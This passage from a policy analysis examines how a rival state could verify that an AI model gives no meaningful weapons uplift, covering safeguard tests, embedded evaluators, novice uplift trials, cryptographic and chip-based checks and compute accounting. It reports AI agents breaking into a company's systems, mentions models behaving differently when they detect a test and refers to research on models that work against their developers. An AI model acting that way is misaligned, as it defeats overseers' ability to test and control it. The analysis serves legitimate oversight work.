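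Every system in that study would fail to comply with a ban that required unbreakable safeguards. State A's institute would have to specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand, and from how skilled an attacker, and then pay skilled attackers to put in at least that much effort.

Even a long attack on the public product can miss gaps elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap of this kind in its August 2026 risk report. A tester with an ordinary customer account would have had no reason to notice it. An institute therefore needs enough of the company's logs to confirm that the filters were running on every account that had no recorded exemption.

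### Writing the verdict

After the tests, the institute must reach a judgement from mixed evidence. Model H might beat specialists at answering questions and help graduates write better plans, but make no measurable difference in the laboratory. Such judgements often rest on the opinions of very few people. Much of Anthropic's case on Mythos 5.1 depended on a small group of experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

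A bare "pass" would be of little use to State B. In May 2026 OpenAI recommended that evaluation reports specify which claim a test was meant to check, since the software around a model can change its performance. A useful verdict would also include the exact version of the model, the threshold, the hours of elicitation, the uncertainty in each result, anything the testers could not examine and any disagreement among the experts. The institute would keep a secret version that includes the tasks themselves. The British institute already withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot fully check its results.

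### The institute as certifier

State B's first reason to doubt State A's testers is that State A employs them. The institute's director answers to a government that would be embarrassed by a finding of breach and may want the company to succeed. The British institute belongs to the ministry that promotes the country's AI industry, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce. NIST states that CAISI takes part in the international network to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". This is not improper, but Beijing would hardly regard CAISI as a neutral judge of American models, and Washington would be equally wary of a Chinese certificate.

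An institute without legal powers also depends on developers to share their models, and a company can be slower to share its next one if the institute publishes a damaging result. The AI Security Institute works with companies to find and repair weaknesses in their safeguards. This makes the products safer, but the institute later judges protections it helped to improve. In its trends report, the institute calls the two systems in the safeguard comparison Model A and Model B and says it does not aim to compare particular developers. Leaving out the names probably helps keep companies cooperative, but State B could not use an anonymous result to decide anything about Model H.

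Staffing is also difficult, particularly for nuclear weapons, because only people with security clearance may know whether an answer is correct. Without them, testers could miss a dangerous answer or flag a harmless one. For this reason, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear stockpile, has helped Anthropic test its models. Borrowing such experts solves the technical problem, but State B may distrust them because they come from the defence establishment that runs Model M.

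### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised another kind of check. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and public concern was high. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

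Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses weaknesses in the company's procedures and dangers that arise while the company is still using the model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was writing about AI systems that escape control. The argument also applies to weapons, because an evaluator inside the company could find an unreleased model or a group of accounts without filters.

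Anthropic was the first to act. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as the company's first embedded evaluator. It acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

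The companies then disagreed with evaluators over publication. As late as 5 October, both sought strict editorial control, according to people quoted in The Indian Express's *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic's terms of 15 October were more generous. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risk, and METR may challenge a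 redaction in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has much weaker terms. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, the part of the programme most relevant to the proposed ban. But it has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, which covers narrow investigations, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

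OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and look for signs that models work against their developers, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. None of the published assignments is a test of weapons uplift.

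Critics said that the access fell well short of Altman's promise. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). No evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed said they feared it was retreating from the commitment. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge, and the published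 terms support his judgment.

As of late November 2026, the September promise has produced one serious arrangement for general risk, at Anthropic, and a narrow review of its work on chemical and biological weapons. State B could learn something from either, but it would notice that the developers chose their own examiners and could end the arrangements at any time.

### Making the institute more independent

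State A could pass laws that remove most of its institute's dependence on developers. If the institute could use the ministry's existing power to demand Model H, it would no longer need the company's goodwill. Public money or a compulsory levy on all large developers would keep any one company from paying its own examiner. Staff could face a waiting period before taking a job with a developer. The institute could also copy the best of the embedded evaluators' terms, such as METR's right to dispute a redaction publicly and Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work.

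The institute's dependence on the government is harder to remove. State A could reduce it by moving the institute out of the ministry that promotes AI, giving its director a fixed term and letting it publish summaries without a minister's approval. Private evaluators could also repeat a sample of its tests. But the institute would still be an agency of State A, and its most sensitive findings would still be secret.

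State B would probably care more about steps that make a result hard to fake. State A's institute could give its threshold and test plan to a third country before it received Model H, so that nobody could change them after seeing the scores. It could also let foreign specialists watch the harmless stand-in tests and choose which ones to repeat. State A could take both steps without changing its law or showing anyone a weapons question.

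## What a finding of no meaningful uplift can prove

Suppose State A's institute tests Model H with its protections switched off and reports a negative finding, meaning no meaningful uplift. State A's ministry then sends the written finding to State B. The more likely State A would be to send the same document if Model H were dangerous, the less State B should rely on it.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

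A run of failed tests does not prove that a model gives no meaningful uplift, though one sound demonstration of uplift would disprove it. The model may lack the ability, but the testers may also have prompted it poorly or chosen tasks that don't represent weapons work well. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a low score may not show how much they would help a real user.

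A recent test of ordinary laboratory judgement shows that a model's score can fall well short of what it knows. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, asked what the laboratory should do next, and marked the answers against criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. Each agent had one attempt at each task. The two best agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. When Reilly and colleagues added one-sentence hints, they found that the agents already had the relevant knowledge.

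Whether such hints matter for a ban depends on the user. A specialist could supply them and get much more out of the agents, while a novice probably wouldn't know what to say. The 41% could fairly indicate how much help a novice would get but badly understate how much a trained biologist would get.

Written tests can also overstate uplift, because a high score does not mean that a model can help a beginner at a laboratory bench. An institute that relied on written tests alone might report uplift that doesn't exist. That error would deprive State A of a useful model but would not endanger State B.

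### Fifty failures in a row

Even with perfect elicitation, testers can miss a capability by chance. Suppose they ask Model H 50 times for a correct plan for a stand-in task, and it fails every time. A model that succeeded 2% of the time would also fail all 50 attempts in more than a third of such tests.

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails 50 independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. This chance shrinks as *p* rises and reaches 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so statisticians call 5.8% the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a close approximation of the bound, which is 6% here. Testers would need 299 straight failures to bring the bound below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

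The bound applies to a single attempt, but a determined user can keep trying. If the true rate were 5.8%, a dozen attempts would give about an even chance of getting at least one correct plan. The user would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones, which is easier for a specialist than for a novice.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real users would try. Fifty variations on one clumsy question amount to far fewer than 50 independent attempts. The 5.8% limit applies only to the testers' methods on the testers' task, and State B may know better methods.

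Uplift is also hard to measure because it compares two groups, and chance affects the results of both. If 50 novices with the internet and 50 novices with Model H all fail the same task, the results are compatible with no uplift. They are also compatible with a model that raises the success rate from almost nothing to 5%, which would be an enormous relative increase. State A's test plan requires that users of Model H be no more than twice as likely to succeed. That threshold would be useless for a task this hard, and a limit in percentage points would work better.

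### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory ran into these problems. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the then-leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and 76 to use only the internet. Each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

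The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. They received only safety training and, before the researchers divided them into groups, four hours of training on how to use AI models. They had to find out how to do each task and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced which sample.

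The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

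From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, far more than did. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the low rates that actually occurred, the trial would have missed a model that doubled the odds of success about 64% of the time, and one that tripled them about 27% of the time, even if nobody cheated. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as took part, to have a 90% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds.

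A state that wanted a negative finding could get one without falsifying anything, by running a small trial of a very hard task. A state reviewing the finding should ignore the phrase "no statistically significant difference" and check the upper end of the confidence interval for uplift. If that is above the threshold, the trial has not ruled out meaningful uplift.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the main outcome's by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 86%. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been with more successes, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial.

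In a trial run by the nonprofit Active Site, 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days earlier. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend but notes that it was not statistically significant.

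The trial is good evidence against the most alarming expectations. In mid-2025, access to the best models did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. Hong and colleagues conclude that an average effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a doubling. If State A's institute had obtained these results with Model H, and the threshold were a doubling of novices' success rate, it could not honestly have reported either a pass or a breach.

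The trial also does not cover other kinds of user. Participants could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so more practised users might have gained more. On the other hand, participants did not have to buy supplies or set up a laboratory, as a real plotter would. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

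### What the transcripts added

A null result also doesn't explain why the AI helped so little. The barrier may have been tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing the work, which better text from a model would not supply. Or the models may have given bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

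In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the RAND think tank, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They reported on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 before doing any laboratory work. Participants can do this step on a computer, where a language model ought to be useful.

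The trial team originally counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the assembly. That would put success at the hands-on stage at about 21% and make practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks, they found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong assembly method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

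The 41% is probably an overestimate, because those who chose wrongly might also have been worse at lab work, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. Still, much of what had looked like a lack of manual skill was a failure to choose correctly, which a better model could prevent. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. This suggests that a repeat of the trial could find more uplift, but rereading old conversations cannot establish how novices would do with new models.

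For State B, the reason for a finding of no meaningful uplift matters nearly as much as the finding itself. If the reason is people's lack of manual skill, the finding would probably still hold after the next model release, but if it is the model's mistakes, the finding could be out of date within months.

### Arguing from inability

State A can't base its whole case for Model H on one trial, so it would have to combine several kinds of evidence. Industries such as aviation and medical devices do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a technology is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements mentions requiring safety cases for AI. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI.

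A safety case for Model H could rest on its filters, in which case it would support the safeguard claim. To support the capability claim, it has to argue from inability, which means showing that the model could not cause the harm even if nothing held it back. The argument might run as follows:

1. Anyone trying to make a weapon covered by the ban must get through at least one of a known set of difficult stages.
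2. A model that could give meaningful help with any of those stages would also help people with the institute's stand-in tasks.
3. The testers got at least as much out of Model H as a determined user would.
4. People using Model H still did not pass the threshold on the stand-in tasks.

If all four statements are true, Model H cannot give meaningful uplift. Each statement needs its own evidence. The first depends on people who know how weapons programmes succeeded and failed, the second on comparisons between the stand-in tasks and the real work, the third on the elicitation log, and the fourth on statistics.

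Small doubts about each statement add up. If State B is 90% confident in each of the four statements, and its doubts are independent, it should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. The conclusion could still be true if one statement were false, but State A would not have shown it.

The second step often depends on an assumption about people. State A might argue, for example, that written tests exaggerate the danger because novices lack laboratory skill. In October 2026, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, warned against relying on this assumption. Drawing on the combined laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists, it argued that some misuse of biology requires only basic laboratory skills. This is expert opinion that the paper did not test, but the trial of novices gives it some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to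 be difficult without a teacher, but more than half of the people who had only the internet learned to do it. The trial also partly supports State A's argument, because very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

A rival state can dispute an argument more easily when it is set out in steps. State B might accept the statistics but reject the list of difficult stages because its own scientists know of another route. It could tell State A that the list is incomplete and keep the route itself secret. With only a certificate, the two governments would have nothing so specific to discuss.

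### How far a certificate should move State B

Suppose that before any certificate arrives, State B thinks there is a 20% chance that State A is cheating, meaning that State A knows Model H gives meaningful uplift and is hiding it. State B also has to estimate how likely State A would be to produce a certificate in each case. Say the chance is 95% if State A is complying, allowing for the occasional false alarm, and 70% if it is cheating.

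In 100 situations like this one, State A would comply in 80 and receive a certificate in 76 of those. It would cheat in the other 20 and still receive a certificate in 14. State B would therefore see 90 certificates, 14 of them in cases where State A is cheating. When State B sees a certificate, its estimate of the chance that State A is cheating should fall from 20% to about 16%, which is unlikely to change any decision.

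These numbers are invented, but the trial of novices suggests they are reasonable. A test as weak as that one would miss a doubling of the odds 64% of the time even if everyone were honest. A government willing to choose lenient testers or stop elicitation early could probably get a pass at least as often.

Now suppose that State B's own specialists take part. They choose some of the tasks and do some of the elicitation, so a cheating State A obtains a certificate only 20% of the time. In the same 100 situations, 76 certificates come from compliance and four from cheating, and suspicion falls to 5%. The effect of a certificate also depends on how suspicious State B was at the start:

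| State B's suspicion beforehand | After State A's own certificate | After joint testing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% |
| 80% | 75% | 46% |

State A's own certificate does little to change State B's level of suspicion, whatever that level is. Repeating the certification would not help much, because a state that could arrange the first pass could probably arrange the next. Joint testing makes a large difference when State B is moderately suspicious, but a State B that is already 80% sure of cheating would remain worried even after a joint test.

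A missing certificate can be more informative than one that arrives. If State A had promised a certificate and none arrived, State B's suspicion would rise from 20% to 60% if State A did its own testing, and to 80% if the two states tested jointly. A compliant State A would therefore want to avoid delays and false alarms, and it might hesitate to promise a joint test unless it was confident of passing.

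State B should also distinguish cheating from honest error. State A may sincerely believe that Model H is harmless because its testers missed something. Observers who only check that the institute followed its plan could catch fraud, but they would miss whatever the testers missed. Specialists who bring their own methods might also find the error.

### Can rivals ever believe a negative finding?

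Sceptics can argue that a rival's negative finding will never be worth much. A state that has built a model useful for weapons work has strong reason to hide it, and it controls the testers, the tasks and the time. State B could demand better tests, but nobody has tests good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how countries could evaluate each other's models. It concluded that many important properties might remain unverifiable even if engineers solved the problems of security and of confirming which model was under test, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage. MIRI, whose staff wrote that report, said in 2026 that AI abilities were still outpacing testers' ability to measure them. Both judgements are harder to dismiss because they come from people who want agreements on AI to work.

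The sceptics have two further arguments. First, the test most likely to convince State B would use State B's most realistic tasks and best methods on an unprotected Model H, but State A would not want to expose the model and State B would not want to reveal what it knows about weapons. Second, State B worries most about State A's own experts, and no published trial has included them. METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the trial of novices, expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder to design.

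Those who think a negative finding can be credible argue that State B only needs enough confidence to decide whether to keep to the ban itself. Scher and Thiergart describe verification as a way of giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, which does not require proof. If State B began with a 20% suspicion that State A was cheating, a fall to 5% could be enough. Getting below 10% would take a joint test that a cheating State A passed no more than about 42% of the time, which is a modest requirement. Getting below 1% would take a test that caught about 96% of cheats, and no existing method comes near that.

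The best argument for letting State B's specialists test State A's model is that State B can otherwise say State A's institute didn't try hard enough to find a dangerous ability. That objection is much weaker if State B's own specialists have had the unprotected model for weeks, wanted to find something and failed. Greater access can also compensate for immature methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest that interviews and whistleblower protection would help verify many kinds of claim, and an engineer who knew that the institute had cut its elicitation short could say so.

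Null results have also changed minds before. According to METR, the trial of novices surprised most specialists and forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial had funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading AI companies, which might have made people suspicious of a reassuring result. But the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used AI. Unlike rival governments, though, these specialists and forecasters had no stake in disbelieving the result.

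The sceptics are right about certificates that a state issues for its own models. Their "never" goes too far, because it treats anything short of proof as worthless. A negative finding between rivals could be credible if it met the following conditions:

1. *A plan fixed in advance.* Along with its threshold and test plan, State A gives a third country its rule for handling inconclusive results.
2. *A rival's hands on the model.* State B's specialists choose some of the tasks, carry out some of the elicitation on the unprotected model and can state publicly whether they had enough time.
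3. *A test that can detect uplift.* The testers give one group help that is known to work, such as a human tutor, and confirm that this group does better.
4. *A margin.* The upper end of the uncertainty range lies below the threshold, with room for what better elicitation might add.
5. *A narrow claim.* The finding names the version of the model, the kind of user and the kinds of weapon it covers, and it has an expiry date. State B also has some way to check that the tested model is the one in use.

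The trial of novices shows that a plan can change even when nobody is acting in bad faith. Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success in one task, after the trial had ended but before they knew which participants had used AI. They said participants had received too little material to reach the original target. Independent researchers will probably accept this, but a rival government would want its own evidence of when and why the change was made. The trial also offers a model for the second condition. The statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers published by a US government service, and the team had registered in advance which numbers it would use. Two rivals could pick tasks from a large pool in a similar way, with each side contributing to the random number so that neither had to trust the other's source.

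Negotiators might overlook the third condition. If a task is so hard that almost everyone fails whatever help they get, a dangerous model and a harmless one will produce the same result. The trial of novices had no group with a human tutor, so nobody can tell whether eight weeks was long enough for good advice to make a difference. It would also fail the fourth condition, because its interval extends beyond a doubling. A larger trial could fix both problems, but it would be expensive. This one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, though most of the cost was fixed and would not rise much if the researchers tested several models together.

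The margin will probably be the hardest condition for the strongest models to meet, because their developers already say they cannot rule out meaningful uplift. State A would have a better chance with Model O if that model were well behind the leaders. State B could also download Model O and search for a counterexample itself. If Model H is close to the threshold, even a well-run joint test will probably be inconclusive, and State A would have to rely on its safeguards instead. State B will probably never receive a credible negative finding about Model M, because the defence ministry will keep the model from outside testers.

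## Checking that no model is hidden and that the tested model is the one in use

Even if State B accepted every score in the institute's report on Model H, it could still doubt whether the company is serving customers the same version it handed over, and whether State A listed all its models. More testing cannot settle either doubt, so State B would need evidence about files, chips and people.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

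The cheapest check uses a cryptographic fingerprint. A public formula called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single number in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. For Model H, the check would work like this:

1. The company gives the institute the file of parameters, and the institute computes its fingerprint before testing.
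2. The institute includes the fingerprint in its verdict. State B can read the string but cannot work out the parameters from it.
3. Later, an inspector arrives unannounced, picks some of the company's servers at random and computes the fingerprint of the model running on each.
4. If the strings match, the inspector has found the tested file.

Companies often store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, which barely affects its answers but changes the fingerprint completely, so the company would have to register every version it uses. The fingerprint covers only the files used to compute it, so checking the safeguard claim would require separate fingerprints for the filters. The most serious weakness is in step 3, where a dishonest server could return the expected string while running something else.

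Chips that sign their own records could guard against a server that gives false reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes a chip that uses secure boot, which lets it start only with approved system software. That software records which parameters, code and inputs the chip has loaded, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. A company might still delete a record it wants to hide, so the chip would also keep a running count of records that the company cannot change. A limited version of these signed records already exists as open-source software.

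State B would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and trust that the key is secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign a false record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in security technologies of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would cost $120 billion.

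Verifiers can compare outputs to check which model is in use, without relying on the company's chips. The company logs each question and answer, along with the random numbers the model used to choose its words. Verifiers re-run a sample of the logged questions on the tested model, using computers that both states have secured, and compare the answers. If another model produced 1% of the logged answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Verifiers can accept a close match, since different chips round numbers differently, but a loose standard could let a slightly altered model through. A cheat might also fabricate records that pass the re-run, and researchers have not fully solved that problem.

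| Check | What a match shows | What State B must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | The inspector found the tested file | The machine that computed the fingerprint |
| Signed hardware record | A particular chip ran the tested file on a particular input | The chip's design, manufacture and secret key |
| Re-running logged answers | The tested model could have produced those answers | The computers used for the re-run, and the completeness of the logs |

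State B could also, without permission, question Model H as an ordinary customer and compare the answers with those of the tested copy. But the company might recognise the testers and send them to the approved version. State B also could not use a customer account to check a private copy that the company runs for a government client.

None of these checks covers a conversation the company leaves out of its logs or a server it never shows the inspector. To rule those out, and to look for hidden models, State B needs to know what all the company's chips were doing.

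### Four claims and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four claims:

1. The state's declared computing work happened as described.
2. The models involved have the properties that the rules require.
3. Known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. No large data centre or scattered collection of chips is missing from the declarations.

The checks on Model H's identity address the first claim, and the institute's tests address the second. A complete list of models depends on the last two claims. The scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will fake whichever claim is easiest.

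They then propose six layers of evidence. Each could in principle check all four claims, so one could catch what another misses.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Rivals may not trust the chips, and flaws are hard to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
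| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with declared work | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Deliberate reports from staff | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts from staff | Practised liars may escape notice |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked files | Other states cannot easily check it |

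The scheme covers work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. That scale suits an agreement about the most powerful new models, but a ban on weapons assistance also has to cover much smaller projects.

### Counting the chips

Chips are easier to track than algorithms or data, which anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A registry could therefore start with the manufacturer, which would report each chip and its buyer. Later owners would report when they moved, sold or scrapped it. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips to check that they were at their registered locations.

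Inspectors could start by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could be done immediately if governments let the inspectors in. They would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

A chip registry would have gaps. Companies sold millions of chips before anyone thought of tracking them, and inspectors might never find some of those. A developer could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement. To prevent this, cloud companies everywhere would have to check who was renting large amounts of computing power, and for what.

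No existing body has the power to demand such an inventory, so *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rated it as hard to achieve. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks civil nuclear programmes, receives similar lists of nuclear material from states and compares them with its own inspections and with outside sources such as news reports and trade data. Krawec thought a public database of such sources on AI was much more achievable, since researchers could build one without any government's consent. The database would be incomplete, but State B could use it to find inconsistent declarations.

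Satellites can help find the largest sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists cooling equipment and heat as signs of a data centre, and electricity use as a rough measure of its size. A government could hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a lake or putting it inside a power station. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers. An image might lead inspectors to a building, but it would not show which model was running there.

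### A large training run and a small one

How many violations a chip registry can detect depends on how many chips each violation needs. An H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in AI training. Training often achieves around half of a chip's theoretical maximum, according to Baker and colleagues. At a slightly lower rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.

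Suppose State A secretly trained a powerful new model from scratch, using 10^26 operations. At one chip's daily output, this would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip and its share of the servers and cooling used 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw about 40 megawatts. The project would need a large electricity supply, a conspicuous purchase of chips and probably hundreds of staff, so State B would have a reasonable chance of noticing it.

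Suppose a small team specialised an existing model for weapons work with 10^22 further operations. That would take about 290 chip-days, or 29 chips running for 10 days. The chips would fit in four standard servers and draw about 40 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. They would cost under $900,000 to buy at $30,000 each, or about $21,000 to rent at $3 per chip per hour.

The two projects differ by a factor of 10,000, and a chip registry could detect only the larger one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that around half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent, and it calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Twenty-nine chips are nearly four times as many, but still far closer to eight than to the thousands that the six layers cover.

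The small project needs a capable model to start from. If State A's team can download one, as it could with Model O, checks on large training runs will not stop it. The team would also need only a few chips to run the finished model, since it would have a handful of users instead of millions.

### Accounting for chip time

Even if State B knows where all of State A's large data centres are, it still has to rule out hidden work inside them. It can do this through what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Inspectors establish how long the chips were running, for example with tamper-evident electricity meters. The operator declares every job, and verifiers re-run random parts of them to confirm that they happened. The verifiers then estimate how much chip time the declared jobs needed and check whether the chips ran for longer than that.

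A data centre running 100,000 H100s for 100 days provides 10 million chip-days. A secret run of 10^26 operations would use 29% of them, and careful accounting should expose it. But if the estimates were uncertain by 5%, an operator could hide half a million chip-days, enough for about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and enough for about 1,700 of the small specialisation runs.

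Errors in estimating efficiency can be larger. Suppose the verifiers assume that the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical maximum, but the operator's engineers have reached 50%. Declared work that appears to fill 100 days would then take only 80, leaving the operator 20 days in which it could perform nearly 9 × 10^25 operations. Verifiers can guard against this by assuming close to the best efficiency anyone could achieve, but an honest operator with mediocre engineers would then appear to have unexplained time. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help and watching for patterns of power use that do not fit the declared work.

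Scher and Thiergart favour restricting the flow of data between groups of chips, which would avoid some of this accounting. Each group could still run a model to answer users' questions, but many groups could not train a model together. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. This would make a large training run impractical, though the 128 chips could still complete a run of 10^22 operations in less than three days.

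### What staff and spies can add

The people who work on a project may report it even if its chips go undetected. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with work on its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, and they decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With ten people it would be about 10%, and less if the government had picked them for their loyalty. Teams would shrink if AI systems took over more of the engineering.

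Governments would have to make reporting safe, because a state that monitors its engineers' phones and computers could intercept a message to an anonymous website. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all relevant staff regularly visit an office that the verifiers control, so that a visit does not mark anyone as an informer. The verifiers would show each person the parts of State A's declaration that concern their work and ask whether those parts are accurate. An engineer who did not know of any violation might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong.

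According to Scher, the US securities regulator already pays people who report financial crime 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Money alone might not persuade someone whose relatives were still within the government's reach.

Whistleblowers choose to speak, but interviews may also expose people who are trying to hide something. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at a site. An agreed list of questions would make interviews easier for companies to accept, because they would worry less about losing trade secrets, but it would also make it easier for staff to rehearse their answers. Scher lists lie detectors as a possible tool but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening.

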